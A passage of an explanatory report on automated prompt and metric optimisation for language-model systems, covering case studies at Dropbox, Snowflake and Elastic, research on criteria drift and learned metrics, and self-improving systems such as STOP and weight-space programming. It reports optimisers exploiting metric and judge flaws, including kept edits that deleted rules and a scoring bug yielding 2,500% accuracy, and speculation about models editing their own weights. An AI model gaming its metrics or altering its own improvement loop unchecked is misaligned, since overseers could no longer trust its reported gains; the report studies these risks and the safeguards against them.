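The last change made the judge write its reasons before its scores, without changing the rubric's wording. Wahi thinks this worked because a judge can ignore an instruction in the rubric but can't avoid the order of its output. That is plausible, but the last version matched only three more directories than the original, and each result comes from a single run.

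### Wahi's remedies

Wahi still uses model judges, because code can't assess the meaning of a contract review. The remedy is to treat a judge's verdict as advice and give checks written in code the final say. The main principles are:

- A component that proposes a change should not be able to approve or apply it.
- A failed check in code overrules a model's approval, and a model can never overrule the check.
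- The loop measures every change and undoes it if the score falls.
- The models that diagnose and write changes never see the held-out cases.
- Each set includes a case that no honest answer can pass, so a perfect score triggers an investigation.

Wahi counted 13 automatic rejections or reversals over about 50 rounds. Six of these undid edits that the reviewing model had approved but that lowered the score, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The reviewing model could not predict from reading an edit how the agent would behave with it.

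These checks still rely on correct labels. Deleting the tax rules raised the measured score, so the loop could have kept that edit unless the reviewing model flagged it. To catch it reliably, someone would have to check the labels or notice that important rules had been deleted.

On the largest set, the safeguards were never triggered. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi takes the similar gains as evidence that the improvement generalised, but the held-out gain is only two cases, and rerunning an unchanged set could change the result by one. In the same run, diagnosing, writing and reviewing the edits took about 15,000 tokens, while running the cases took about 45 million.

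The report is self-published, and most of its figures come from single runs with one family of models. Outsiders cannot repeat the work because the systems are internal. The report is also inconsistent in places. For example, a human audit caught the broken judge prompt according to the text, but the same incident is listed among the 13 automatic rejections. The report is therefore better evidence that these failures can happen than that the safeguards prevent them.

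### A relevance judge at Dropbox

Dropbox used DSPy to optimise a model judge for Dash, its workplace search product. The judge rates a document's relevance to a query from 1 to 5. *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy* (Wang and Meyerzon, 2026) describes a metric that averages the squared differences between the judge's ratings and human ratings, scaled so that 0 is perfect agreement and 100 is the worst score. A reply in malformed JSON counts as completely wrong, so the metric also penalises prompts that break the output format.

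Dropbox had hand-tuned a judge prompt for OpenAI's o3 but wanted to move to gpt-oss-120b, a cheaper open model. To adapt the prompt, Dropbox gave GEPA the size and direction of each error, the human rater's explanation and the judge's reasoning. The new prompt reduced the error from 8.83 to 4.86, though part of this gain may be quality that Dropbox lost by moving the old prompt to a different model. Adapting the judge took one to two days, compared with one to two weeks by hand, and the cheaper model let Dropbox label 10 to 100 times as much data for the same money.

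The optimiser also copied keywords, usernames and phrases from the examples into the prompt, which helped on the training examples but not on others. Some candidate prompts changed the rating scale to 1–3 or 1–4. Dropbox then added warnings against both to the feedback its metric returned.

Dropbox then tried the much smaller gemma-3-12b with MIPROv2:

| Prompt | Error | Readable replies | Malformed replies |
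|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.88 | 498 | 358 |
| Optimised | 17.26 | 847 | 9 |

The improvement may have come entirely from better formatting. Wang and Meyerzon don't give the exact penalty for a malformed reply, but if it was 100, malformed replies accounted for about 42 of the original 46.9 points. The average error of the readable replies would then have been about 9 before optimisation and 16 after it, though the later average includes replies to examples that the model had previously failed to format, which may have been harder. Dropbox still decided that the model was too weak for its most demanding uses.

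Several Dropbox systems relied on the o3 judge, so the company did not let the optimiser rewrite the judge's prompt. People explained the judge's worst errors, and the team condensed their explanations into one-line rules. One rule lowers the rating of a document more than a year old unless its content doesn't go out of date. DSPy could only choose which rules to include and how to combine them.

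### From better judges to a better chat agent

Dropbox later used judges as the metric for its Dash chat agent, which searches company documents and answers questions. As Jumani and Meyerzon (2026), in *How we used DSPy to turn AI evaluations into better responses*, explain, this took two searches with different metrics:

1. People rated a sample of internal chats on five qualities, including whether the agent had understood the request and used its search tools well. They also wrote down reasons and recorded types of failure.
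2. DSPy optimised the judges' prompts to agree with these human ratings.
3. GEPA proposed new instructions for the chat agent, ran them on past internal chats, and used the judges' scores and reasons as feedback.

Dropbox compared each new prompt with the one in production on the same examples and tested whether the difference was statistically significant. It reports 26% fewer incomplete answers after launch and 13% fewer answers that missed a key part of the request. Average answer length fell by 9.8%, so the improvement did not come from the agent writing longer answers.

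Jumani and Meyerzon don't say whether people confirmed these improvements. If the same judges measured them, any faults in the judges that GEPA had learned to exploit would also inflate the reported gains. The human ratings in the first step limit this risk, but they were for the old agent's answers. Human ratings of a sample of answers after launch would test whether the gains are real.

### Optimisation as a service

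Snowflake, a data-platform company, offers prompt optimisation as a feature of its database. According to Snowflake's *Cortex AI Function Evaluation and Optimization*, a user supplies:

- the function to improve, which contains a prompt and a model call
- a labelled dataset, ideally of 50 to 200 rows
- a metric, such as an exact match, a model judge or the user's own scoring function
- one or more models to try as the task model
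- a proposer model and a search budget.

GEPA is the service's default optimiser. The service writes new prompts for each model and reports their quality and cost, but does not change the original function. In the documentation's example, one candidate scores 0.9898 at 95% of the original cost, and another scores 0.9778 at 91%. The user decides which is better and whether to create a new function from it. The "cost_first" setting only shortens the text sent to the proposer and does not make the metric favour cheaper candidates.

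A user without labels can have a model write them or generate the whole dataset. A high score then mainly shows agreement with that model. One Snowflake tutorial uses 50 AI-generated support tickets and warns that they are not evidence of accuracy in production. Another Snowflake tutorial uses 40 hand-labelled tickets and has written rules for ambiguous ones, such as that a customer who can't log in to see a bill has an account-access problem, and that a threat to cancel does not change the category. Each company has to decide such rules itself.

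Snowflake's *How Cortex AI Function Studio can help improve quality* (2026), which covers the company's own product, reports that GEPA and a search over models raised accuracy on the Banking77 dataset from 80% to 84%, while the cost per 1,000 rows fell from 2.653 to 1.155 credits. For a company with millions of rows, the 56% saving may matter more than the gain in accuracy.

The company has also developed an optimiser called CoCoEvolve, in which a coding agent proposes the changes. The agent can look up what earlier candidates got right and test a draft on a few rows before submitting it. Snowflake reports these accuracies on held-out questions:

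| Benchmark | Starting version | GEPA | CoCoEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.3% | 68.3% | 79.3% |
| DABStep, hard data-analysis questions | 21.6% | 30.4% | 92.8% |

Snowflake made these measurements of its own optimiser, CoCoEvolve, using a research version that could turn a single model call into a program with several steps. The version customers use only adjusts the prompt and model settings for one call. An earlier Snowflake post, *CoCoEvolve* (2026), reported 89.9% on the hard DABStep questions and acknowledged that the benchmark's organisers had not validated the result.

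GEPA may also have been at a disadvantage in some of Snowflake's tests. In one, it used up to 71% of its budget on versions with faulty database code. Each failure returned a score of zero without the error message. Including the message might have narrowed the gap.

Another Snowflake test shows that a candidate can score well with mostly wrong rules. The task was to predict how many digits of a six-digit code remained valid under 12 hidden rules. A competing optimiser called AdaEvolve got 45 of the 50 examples right, but only two of its 12 rules applied to the correct digits. CoCoEvolve recovered all 12 rules and got all 50 examples right. In most real tasks, nobody knows the true rules, so the same problem could go unnoticed at 90% accuracy.

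### Optimising the number of model calls

A team can also decide that accuracy isn't what needs improving. The internal security team at the software company Elastic runs 14 agents, some of which investigate security alerts. The team considered their verdicts correct but found that they made up to 19 model calls for work that needed about 8. Each call includes the conversation so far, so extra calls are expensive. The team chose the number of calls as its main target and worked through five steps by hand:

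1. Record the current number of calls and tokens for each agent.
2. Run two to four representative test conversations per agent.
3. Read the traces for waste, such as repeated searches.
4. Revise the instructions and measure again in a test environment.
5. Keep measuring in production in case the waste returns.

On the same workload, the agents then needed 7 to 9 calls. One recommended instruction is to finish a checklist and give a verdict even if some explanations remain unexplored. That saves calls, but it could make an agent miss an attack that a longer investigation would have found. Counting calls can't detect such a mistake, and a few test conversations may not include one.

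Elastic measures verdict accuracy separately. In another account, it reports that accuracy rose from 60% to 92% with the same models after the team gave the agents more context, including the reasons for closing similar cases over the past 30 days. A search that scored only the number of calls would not have selected for that improvement.

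## Studies of how people choose and revise metrics

Elastic's team chose to count model calls, and no optimiser could have made that choice for them. People also have to settle everything else that a search takes as given. For the support desk, the decisions come in roughly this order:

| Decision | In the ticket program |
|---|---|
| What counts as success | The right team and a reply within policy, but not speed or customer satisfaction |
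| Which examples and labels represent the task | Last month's tickets, with teams assigned by senior staff |
| How to weight the aims | 0.8 for routing and 0.2 for policy |
| Which requirements are hard limits | Never reveal another customer's data |
| What feedback to write | "The customer is locked out, and accounts handles access" |
| What the optimiser may change | Both instructions, but no demonstrations |
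| The budget | 1,330 metric calls |
| Whether to deploy the winner | Only after support staff have read 50 of its replies |
| When to revise the metric | After a policy change, a new judge model or a new kind of complaint |

DSPy does not pick an optimiser for the developer, but it lets the developer protect part of a program from later optimisation. If the company builds an already optimised `Route` into a larger program, a second search leaves `Route` unchanged. DSPy's guidance for small or unrepresentative sets of examples is to tune instructions before demonstrations, because demonstrations tend to fit the particular examples they came from.

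### What a weight means

Suppose a search on 100 validation tickets produces two good candidates, X and Y:

| Candidate | Correct team | Reply within policy | Score with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Score with weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 60% | 0.840 | 0.780 |
| Y | 84% | 80% | 0.832 | 0.824 |

X scores higher than Y with the first pair of weights and lower with the second. The company can't use the optimiser to find out which pair is right, because the tickets, labels and replies are the same in both cases.

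The company can make the choice easier by turning the weights into a question about harm. X sends 6 more tickets to the right team, and Y writes 20 more replies within policy. If w is the weight on routing, the candidates tie when

```
0.06 · w = 0.20 · (1 − w),   so w ≈ 0.77
```

X is therefore better only if one misrouted ticket does more harm than about 3.3 replies that break policy. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 imply a harm ratio of 4, which favours X, while weights of 0.6 and 0.4 imply a ratio of 1.5, which favours Y. If a misrouted ticket takes up ten minutes of staff time and a reply that breaks policy takes up five, the ratio is 2 and the company should prefer Y.

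Even with the first pair of weights, one more misrouted ticket would lower X's score by 0.008 and produce a tie.

A developer who changes the weights afterwards may not need a new search. DSPy can keep every candidate from a GEPA run, with its score on each validation example. Under the 0.8/0.2 rule a ticket can score only 0, 0.2, 0.8 or 1, so the developer can work out each candidate's two success rates and apply the new weights. But the old weights influenced which candidates GEPA developed further, so a search with the new weights might find a better candidate than Y.

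### Hard limits

A weighted sum allows good routing to make up for a terrible reply. The company may not accept that for a reply that reveals another customer's data. It could give such a reply a score of zero, whatever the routing, or reject any candidate that ever writes one. But Han and Kim's all-or-nothing metric lowered accuracy, which is a reason not to treat every requirement this way.

A limit in the metric also affects only which candidate the optimiser selects. A candidate that reveals no private data on 100 validation tickets could still reveal it on up to 3% of all tickets (the upper bound at 95% confidence). If the company can't tolerate that, it needs ordinary code that checks each reply before it is sent.

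### Criteria drift

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that people often work out what they want while grading results. The decisions described above all assume that people know this before they see the results.

Nine practitioners used EvalGen, a tool in which GPT-4 suggests criteria and writes several possible checks for each one, either in code or as a prompt for a model judge. The user marks outputs good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that agree best with those marks. The participants were recruited through a Twitter post and were the first nine who had experience of building software with language models. The supplied task was to check the output of a GPT-3.5 Turbo prompt that extracted up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets. Participants had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud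 as they worked.

Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading changed their criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*. Participants added criteria when they came across a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants first rejected any output that contained an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities were proper nouns.

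People also interpret the same criterion differently. The prompt banned hashtags as entities. For a tweet containing "#Nike", one participant wanted the program to leave Nike out altogether, while another accepted "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both participants the same check, which looked for the # character. More grading would not have helped the first participant, because all of EvalGen's candidate checks implemented the criterion incorrectly in similar ways.

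When asked whether the finished checks agreed with their grades, participants gave answers from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with a median of 4. Some of the grades were themselves unreliable. One participant twice marked an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier grades.

In a separate test without the participants, Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, a tool that chooses criteria automatically. On product descriptions, EvalGen used human-chosen criteria to produce four checks that caught 73% of the bad outputs, while SPADE's nine checks caught 49%. Both sets rejected 39% of the good outputs. On summaries of medical calls, choosing the criteria by hand did not help, and both tools caught only a third of the bad outputs. Neither tool's checks would make a dependable metric on either task.

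The user study was small, its sessions were short, and nobody followed the participants long enough to learn whether their criteria would settle. Most participants worked on a task they had not chosen, so some of the drift in their criteria may have been ordinary learning that would stop after a few hours. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, because participants adapted them to the outputs they saw, and new outputs keep arriving. They compare this to the way courts keep interpreting the law as new cases come in.

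### What drift means for a metric fixed in advance

An optimiser needs its metric at the start, when people have usually seen only the starting program's outputs. The search may then produce kinds of output that nobody has graded. Perhaps no reply at the support desk quoted the policy before the search, so the company had no opinion on how much quotation was too much until it read the winning program's replies.

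The metric can still stay fixed during each search, but the first version is only a draft. A company could work like this:

1. Grade some of the starting program's outputs before writing the metric. One of Shankar and colleagues' participants thought that the tool should make everyone look at 20 first.
2. Run a short search.
3. Grade the winner's outputs without looking at their scores.
4. Revise the criteria, and regrade any earlier outputs that the revision affects.
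5. Rescore the old candidates with the new metric before searching again.

Without the regrading in step 4, some labels would follow the old reading of a criterion and others the new one, and the optimiser would optimise for both.

Revision can also lower the standard. The change from "all" to "most" proper nouns may have been a sensible correction, or the participants may have got used to what the model produced. If the company relaxes a rule because the program keeps breaking it, the score rises even though the replies are no better. Before relaxing a rule, the company could ask whether it would accept the same reply from a new employee.

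### Ratings that vary from week to week

Shankar and colleagues saw people change their minds within an hour. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, studied changes over a longer period. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven research ideas in each of two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Six of the ideas came from an AI system and the seventh came from a published paper. The seventh was the same in both rounds, but the participants did not know it would return.

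Ratings of the repeated idea were only moderately consistent, with a reliability of 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings. One person's rating would have to change by 4.4 points on the ten-point scale before the researchers could confidently call it a change of opinion. The average rating rose by 0.44 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no general shift. The importance participants gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change significantly either.

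Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned a model judge to the first set of ratings and used it to choose a second batch of AI ideas. Participants rated this batch 0.29 points higher than the first. But the rating of the unchanged idea rose by more than that, and the change after correcting for this was −0.16. The researchers conclude that the gain from tuning was temporary. The evidence for this is weak, because the interval around the corrected figure runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so the real gain could be larger than the raw 0.29. Nearly half the ideas were also the same in both batches, which would hide some of any improvement.

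There is firmer evidence that a single rating from a single expert is noisy. A company that grades replies before and after a search could include some unchanged replies in the second batch. If the grades for those replies also rise, the graders have become more generous, and the company should not attribute the whole improvement to the optimiser.

### How product teams evaluate their work

van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, in fields from healthcare to law. They held the interviews between February and May 2025. Twelve interviewees began with "vibe checks", informal tries to see whether the outputs felt right. Seventeen collected feedback from users and 15 worked with experts. Thirteen had tried automated tests, but only three were actively using a model judge.

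Fourteen people described turning vague qualities into something they could assess. One, who worked on an educational platform, noted what he liked and disliked in the outputs and wrote criteria from those notes. This is much the same process as criteria drift, but deliberate.

Some choices of metric had little to do with optimisation. A content moderation team reported F1 because colleagues could follow a single number, even if they didn't know how it was calculated. F1 weights precision and recall equally, so an optimiser using it would apply a trade-off the team had chosen to keep its reports simple. The team might well think missing a threat is worse than removing a harmless post.

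In tests of a car's voice interface, when the system did something loosely related to a request, the engineers called it a bug but the user was delighted. An optimiser would therefore favour different prompts or pipelines depending on whether engineers or drivers labelled the outputs.

Several teams had plenty of evaluation data but couldn't tell whether the prompt, the document search or the model was at fault, so they could not turn the data into improvements. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the results-actionability gap. An optimiser could close part of the gap by trying changes to the prompts and measuring the effect, but only for a team with a metric that runs automatically. Many teams seem not to have one. Van der Maden and colleagues summarise a study of Microsoft teams by Nahar and colleagues, in which only 36.3% of 332 survey respondents reported proper evaluation mechanisms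 and 46.5% reported choosing metrics ad hoc.

### How many teams use an optimiser

The best available figure comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They surveyed people who build agents, advertising the survey through a summit and an online course at UC Berkeley, an industry meetup, and social and professional networks. Of 306 valid responses, 86 concerned systems in production or pilot use. They also interviewed 20 teams, starting with their own contacts at large technology companies and then widening the search.

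Fifty-three of the 86 answered the question about how they wrote their prompts:

- 34% wrote them by hand.
- 45% drafted them by hand with help from a language model.
- 9%, or about five systems, used a prompt optimiser such as DSPy.

Only one of the 20 interviewed teams had explored automated optimisation.

With so few answers, even a random sample would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 4% to 20%. This sample was not random, and it probably leaned towards people who had heard of optimisers. Agrawal, who led the work on GEPA, co-wrote the paper and works at Berkeley, where some of the respondents were recruited. But the data are from April to November 2025 and GEPA only appeared that July, so the share may have grown since.

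The interviewed teams said they valued methods that they could control and understand, and that let them make changes quickly. Pan and colleagues also speculate that optimisers create extra engineering work. A lack of metrics may be just as important. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with expected outputs. Among the 31 systems with data on evaluation methods, 74% had people check outputs, 52% used model judges and 42% used rules. One team's agent prepares requests for insurance approval, and the team finds out about mistakes when a patient's approval is late or money is lost, which is too slow for an optimiser that needs a thousand scores.

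### Learning the metric from labels

A team that can't write a formula may still be able to say which outputs are good. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, build a metric from fewer than 100 human ratings:

1. A language model proposes criteria and rubrics for the task, which become 17 metrics that use a model judge.
2. The software adds metrics from a bank of 48 existing ones and narrows the pool to the 30 that seem most relevant.
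3. It runs these on the rated outputs and gives each metric a weight that reflects how closely its scores follow the ratings.
4. It keeps the five metrics with the largest weights, recalculates the weights, and drops any newly generated metric whose weight is negative.

If X holds the metrics' standardised scores and y the human ratings, the weights w are

```
w* = argmax cov(Xw, y)²,   with the length of w fixed at 1
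```

The solution weights each metric in proportion to its correlation with the ratings. If "follows policy" has a correlation of 0.6 and "polite tone" has 0.3, the first gets twice the weight. The method does not discount overlap, so two metrics that measure nearly the same quality both get their full weight, and that quality counts almost twice.

Ryan and colleagues compared the result with a single model judge that received the instructions originally written for human raters. These are the values of Kendall's tau between each metric and the human ratings:

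| What people rated | Judge, GPT-4o mini | AutoMetrics, GPT-4o mini | Judge, Qwen3 32B | AutoMetrics, Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | 0.272 | 0.321 | 0.294 | 0.316 |
| Chatbot answers | 0.259 | 0.324 | 0.334 | 0.342 |
| Product descriptions | 0.161 | 0.334 | 0.272 | 0.382 |
| Code suggestions | 0.069 | 0.160 | 0.025 | 0.145 |
| Travel plans | 0.199 | −0.034 | 0.276 | 0.365 |

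AutoMetrics did better in nine of the ten comparisons, though some differences were small. With GPT-4o mini, it failed on travel plans, which had only 37 rated examples for training. Even at the best value, 0.382, the metric orders about 69% of pairs the same way people do, ignoring ties. In the tests of different sample sizes, adding ratings beyond about 80 did not help.

Ryan and colleagues also used a learned metric in a GEPA search for an airline service agent. The agent completed 60% of 25 test tasks before optimisation, 68% after a search with the benchmark's own pass/fail check, and 72% after a search with the learned metric. The last two differ by one task, so the learned metric did about as well as the benchmark's check. The researchers learned the metric from the pass/fail results of repeated runs on 25 training tasks, not from people's ratings, so the experiment doesn't show that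 a metric learned from ratings would work as well.

### The case for learned metrics, and the objection

People often find it easier to judge an output than to state a rule. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study thought it hard to know the right criterion "until you see it". Labels capture such judgments without asking anyone whether policy should have a weight of 0.2 or 0.4. A team can also inspect the learned weights to see what its graders seem to care about, and object if it looks wrong. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) takes a similar approach with Attune, a tool that infers scoring rules from outputs by finding what those with the same score have in common and what separates them from the rest.

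One objection to learning a metric from ratings is that the metric still reflects value judgements, but they are harder to see. Someone must decide who does the rating, which outputs they see and what question they answer. Suppose a support desk learns its metric from customers' thumbs up and down. Customers like replies that promise a refund, but the desk's policy forbids such promises. The policy check would then correlate negatively with the ratings, and AutoMetrics would drop it even though the regression was working correctly. The optimiser would then learn to promise refunds.

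A correlation can mislead even when the ratings are honest. If careful replies happen to be long, a length metric will get a high weight, and an optimiser can raise the score by padding replies. Ryan and colleagues warn that learned metrics can pick up quirks of the dataset, and they want domain experts to remove metrics that correlate only by accident.

Learned metrics can also miss rare but serious faults. If 1% of replies reveal private data, a sample of 80 has a 45% chance of containing none of them, and a metric learned from such a sample would have no basis for penalising the fault. Learned weights seem reasonable for qualities that people trade off every day, such as tone against length, but someone still needs to write down the hard limits.

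### Calibrating a model judge

A smaller step is to keep the written criteria and use human labels to correct the judge. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), people graded 30 answers, and a DSPy optimiser put 20 of them in the judge's prompt as examples. On the other 10, the judge's agreement with people rose from 0.80 to 0.86, a small gain on a very small test.

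Switching to a better model may improve a judge more than calibration does. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) reports that calibration raised a GPT-5.4 judge's agreement with the majority of human votes from 0.40 to 0.48 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.5 reached 0.591. Human experts agreed with one another at only 0.724, so no judge could be expected to get close to 1.

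Labels can also correct the judge's average. Suppose people check a sample and find that the policy judge passes 95% of good replies and 40% of bad ones. If 60% of a candidate's replies are really within policy, the judge will pass

```
0.95 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.73
```

and the company can work backwards from the 73%:

```
(0.73 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.60
```

Dividing by 0.55 nearly doubles any sampling error, so a lenient judge's verdicts carry little information. *The RAT* (2026) reports this problem with a GPT-4o mini judge that passed too many bad answers, and concludes that even a large number of such verdicts can't replace a modest number of human labels.

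The correction also assumes that the judge is equally lenient with every candidate, and optimisation tends to break that assumption. For example, the judge might pass 70% of one candidate's bad replies because they quote the policy. If only 40% of that candidate's replies are within policy, the judge passes 80% of them overall, and the corrected estimate is still 73%. The company would need new human labels for that candidate's replies to notice the error.

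*DIAL* (2026) needs fewer labels because it makes a stronger assumption, that human preferences are a mixture of a few learned patterns. Human comparisons are then needed only to estimate the weight of each pattern, whereas scoring N outputs from comparisons alone requires estimating N − 1 separate numbers. If people care about something that none of the patterns captures, extra comparisons won't add it to the score, and a second model judge may not reveal the omission. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that judges can agree with one another while diverging from human judgment, for example by preferring fluent answers to accurate ones.

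### When to revise the metric

A company has an obvious reason to revise its metric when the policy changes or customers complain about something the metric doesn't measure. A change of judge model is easier to miss, because the scores change while the criteria stay the same. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) tested several such changes, mostly on texts resembling proposals, and found that their size and direction varied with the kind of text. Switching to a different family of models was at least as disruptive as moving to a new version. The paper also notes that a fixed version name doesn't guarantee that the provider hasn't changed the model.

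The company can prepare for this by keeping a set of human-graded replies. When the judge changes, it runs the new one on the same replies and compares the verdicts with the human grades. If the verdicts have changed, it needs to adjust the judge or the pass mark.

The support desk should also check that revising a criterion changes the judge's verdicts. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the researchers kept the answers in 1,000 medical conversations the same and reversed the meaning of the grading criterion. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it did so in only 16.8% of cases with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. The small model that rewrote the criteria may have reversed some of them incorrectly, although the researchers checked the pairs by hand. The support desk could run the same test before its next search by changing "do not promise a refund" to "always promise a refund"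 and seeing whether the judge's verdicts change.

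## How self-improving systems differ

At the support desk, people revise the metric, choose the optimiser and start each search. DSPy's optimisers change a program's prompts, or sometimes its weights, and the code that runs the search stays as DSPy's developers wrote it. Other systems may change more than this, and a few may rewrite the code that does the rewriting. Three questions help to tell them apart:

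- What may the system change?
- Does a change reach the component that makes later changes?
- Who supplies the measure of success?

For an ordinary DSPy run, the answers are prompts and weights, no, and people. (The "self-improving" in DSPy's name refers to programs that supply their own demonstrations.) In a *self-improving system*, changes do reach the component that produces later changes, so one improvement can affect the next. If O is the procedure that makes changes and m is the measure of success, then

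```
DSPy run:                new program = O(program, m)
self-improving system:   new O       = O(O, m)
```

Gains can build on one another only when the search can change the optimiser itself. If a search improves the optimiser, the next search starts with a better one, although it may still find no further improvement.

### Searching over code

DSPy's optimisers rarely change a program's structure. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024), or ADAS, searches for the structure itself. It describes any such method by its search space, search algorithm and evaluation function. A language model called the *meta agent* reads earlier agents and their scores, then writes the code for a new one. The system tests the new agent, stores it with its score and repeats, without ever changing the meta agent. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) gives pseudocode for this loop. Unlike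 MIPROv2, this kind of search could add a third step to the ticket program to check the draft reply.

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) searches over the *harness*, the code that determines what information to store, retrieve and show to a model. Khattab, who led the work on DSPy, is a co-author. A coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, proposes each new harness. Before writing one, it can search a folder that contains the code, scores and full traces of every earlier candidate. The researchers estimate that one evaluation can produce 10 million tokens of these records, compared with about 8,000 for GEPA in the largest setting of its paper.

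The tests used three classification tasks, with GPT-OSS-120B as the task model. The best harness averaged 48.6% on test questions, compared with 40.9% for ACE, the best hand-designed harness. It also used less than a quarter as much added context as ACE. Most of the gain came from predicting criminal charges, where accuracy rose from 29% to 45%. On a chemistry task, accuracy fell from 16% to 14%.

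The detailed records seem to explain much of the method's success. When the proposer could read only the code and scores of earlier candidates, its harnesses had a median accuracy of 34.6%. Adding summaries written by a model raised this to 34.9%, and giving the proposer the full traces raised it to 50.0%. This agrees with the evidence from BudgetAPO that detailed feedback helps.

Meta-Harness has the same objective as a prompt optimiser, and its proposer and task model also stay fixed. Lee and colleagues expect the method to improve as coding agents do, but those improvements would come from the agents' developers.

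### Editing another model's weights

On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Khattab published a blog post on *weight-space programming*, in which a language model reads another model's weights and edits them directly. In their main experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to improve the maths ability of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model. Maier (2026) describes and criticises the experiment in *Weight-Space Programming*.

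Astra could inspect and change Qwen's weights in Python, and had up to 50 forward passes to test Qwen on practice problems. It found that Qwen often repeated itself until it ran out of space. It traced the repetition to a pattern that two layers were adding to the model's internal calculations, and subtracted the pattern from those layers' weights. IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report, identifies the layers as 15 and 19. The edit changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model.

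| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition maths | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K, school maths | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval, following instructions | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that reached the length limit | 93% | 33% |

Most of the gain came from more answers finishing within the limit of 32,768 tokens (last row). About 7% of the MATH-500 answers did so before the edit and about 67% afterwards. If all the correct answers after the edit were among the finished ones, 72% of the finished answers were right, so Qwen could evidently solve many of the problems already. Maier and the researchers agree that the edit removed an obstacle without adding mathematical ability. Astra raised the MATH-500 score of Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

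Maier's main criticism is that the researchers did not compare the edit with other fixes. Qwen's documentation warns that the sampling settings used in the experiment can cause loops. *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), a Russian news report, states that these settings were the same before and after the edit, so the before-and-after comparison is fair. But a developer might get much of the gain by changing the settings, or by removing the repetitive pattern with existing tools for studying neural networks, and the blog post tests neither.

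The researchers also ran Astra only once for each budget, and the results were erratic. With 25 forward passes, the MATH-500 score was only 14.1%, and the IFEval score was 39.9%, compared with 49.0% with 10 passes. Nobody knows how much a second run would differ. However, the researchers released complete logs and the edited weights, and Maier reports that an engineer at Hugging Face rebuilt the model from the logs and repeated the evaluation.

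On the three questions, weight-space programming resembles BootstrapFinetune. It changes the weights of the model that does the task and leaves the model that makes the edits unchanged. The company Cmpnd has packaged it as a prototype DSPy optimiser that accepts a developer's own metric, according to Razzaq's *Cmpnd Releases dspy-wsp*. Cmpnd says that $5 to $10 of calls to Astra improved every decision model it tried, but this is a vendor's claim about its own product.

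Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* reports speculation that a future model might edit its own weights. That would change the answer to the second question, but the models in these experiments were thousands of times smaller than Astra. Astra also read weights with patchy success. In one test, it failed in all four attempts to identify, from the weights alone, a model trained to flatter its users.

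### An optimiser that improves its own code

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, built a system in which the optimiser does work on itself. An *improver* is a program that takes a solution to some task, a function that scores solutions and a language model, and returns a better solution. The researchers wrote a simple first version, the seed improver, which asks the model for several alternatives and returns the one with the highest score. STOP then gives the improver its own code as the solution to be improved:

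```
improver_t = improver_{t−1}(score, improver_{t−1}, model)
```

STOP scores a new improver by running it on ordinary tasks and averaging the scores of the solutions it produces. People choose those tasks and write their scoring functions.

In the main experiment, the ordinary task was a puzzle about strings of ten bits. Each string has a label stating whether the number of 1s in certain secret positions is odd or even, but some labels are wrong. The solution has to predict the correct labels of new strings. With GPT-4 as the model, the average score on new puzzles rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. The researchers then took an improver from the fourth round and tried it on five tasks it had not met:

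| Task | With the seed improver | With the improved improver |
|---|---|---|
| Logic formulas (3-SAT) | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| The same puzzle without wrong labels | 59.3% | 81.7% |
| Dividing a network (maxcut) | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| A string puzzle | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6% | 22.1% |

The improver had therefore become better at improving programs in general, or at least short programs that can be tested quickly. GPT-4 was not shown the bit puzzle while rewriting the improver, which helped because it could not tailor the code to that puzzle.

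STOP's self-improvement loop needs a capable model. With GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, average performance fell, and only 12% of the 25 GPT-3.5 runs gained at least 3%. STOP keeps a single improver at each step, so a bad rewrite is used to generate the next one.

The comparison with the seed improver shows that rewriting helped, but not whether the later rewrites were better because an improved improver wrote them. The seed improver might have found the same changes if it had kept working on its own code.

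STOP also found faults in its scoring. In an early version, the scoring code counted matching labels and divided by the number of test strings. One generated solution returned its predictions in an array of the wrong shape, and its "accuracy" came out at over 1,000%. NumPy, the numerical library in use, can do this by comparing every prediction with every label. With 50 strings that makes 2,500 comparisons, and if half of them match, the calculation is

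```
1,250 matches / 50 strings = 25, or 2,500% accuracy
```

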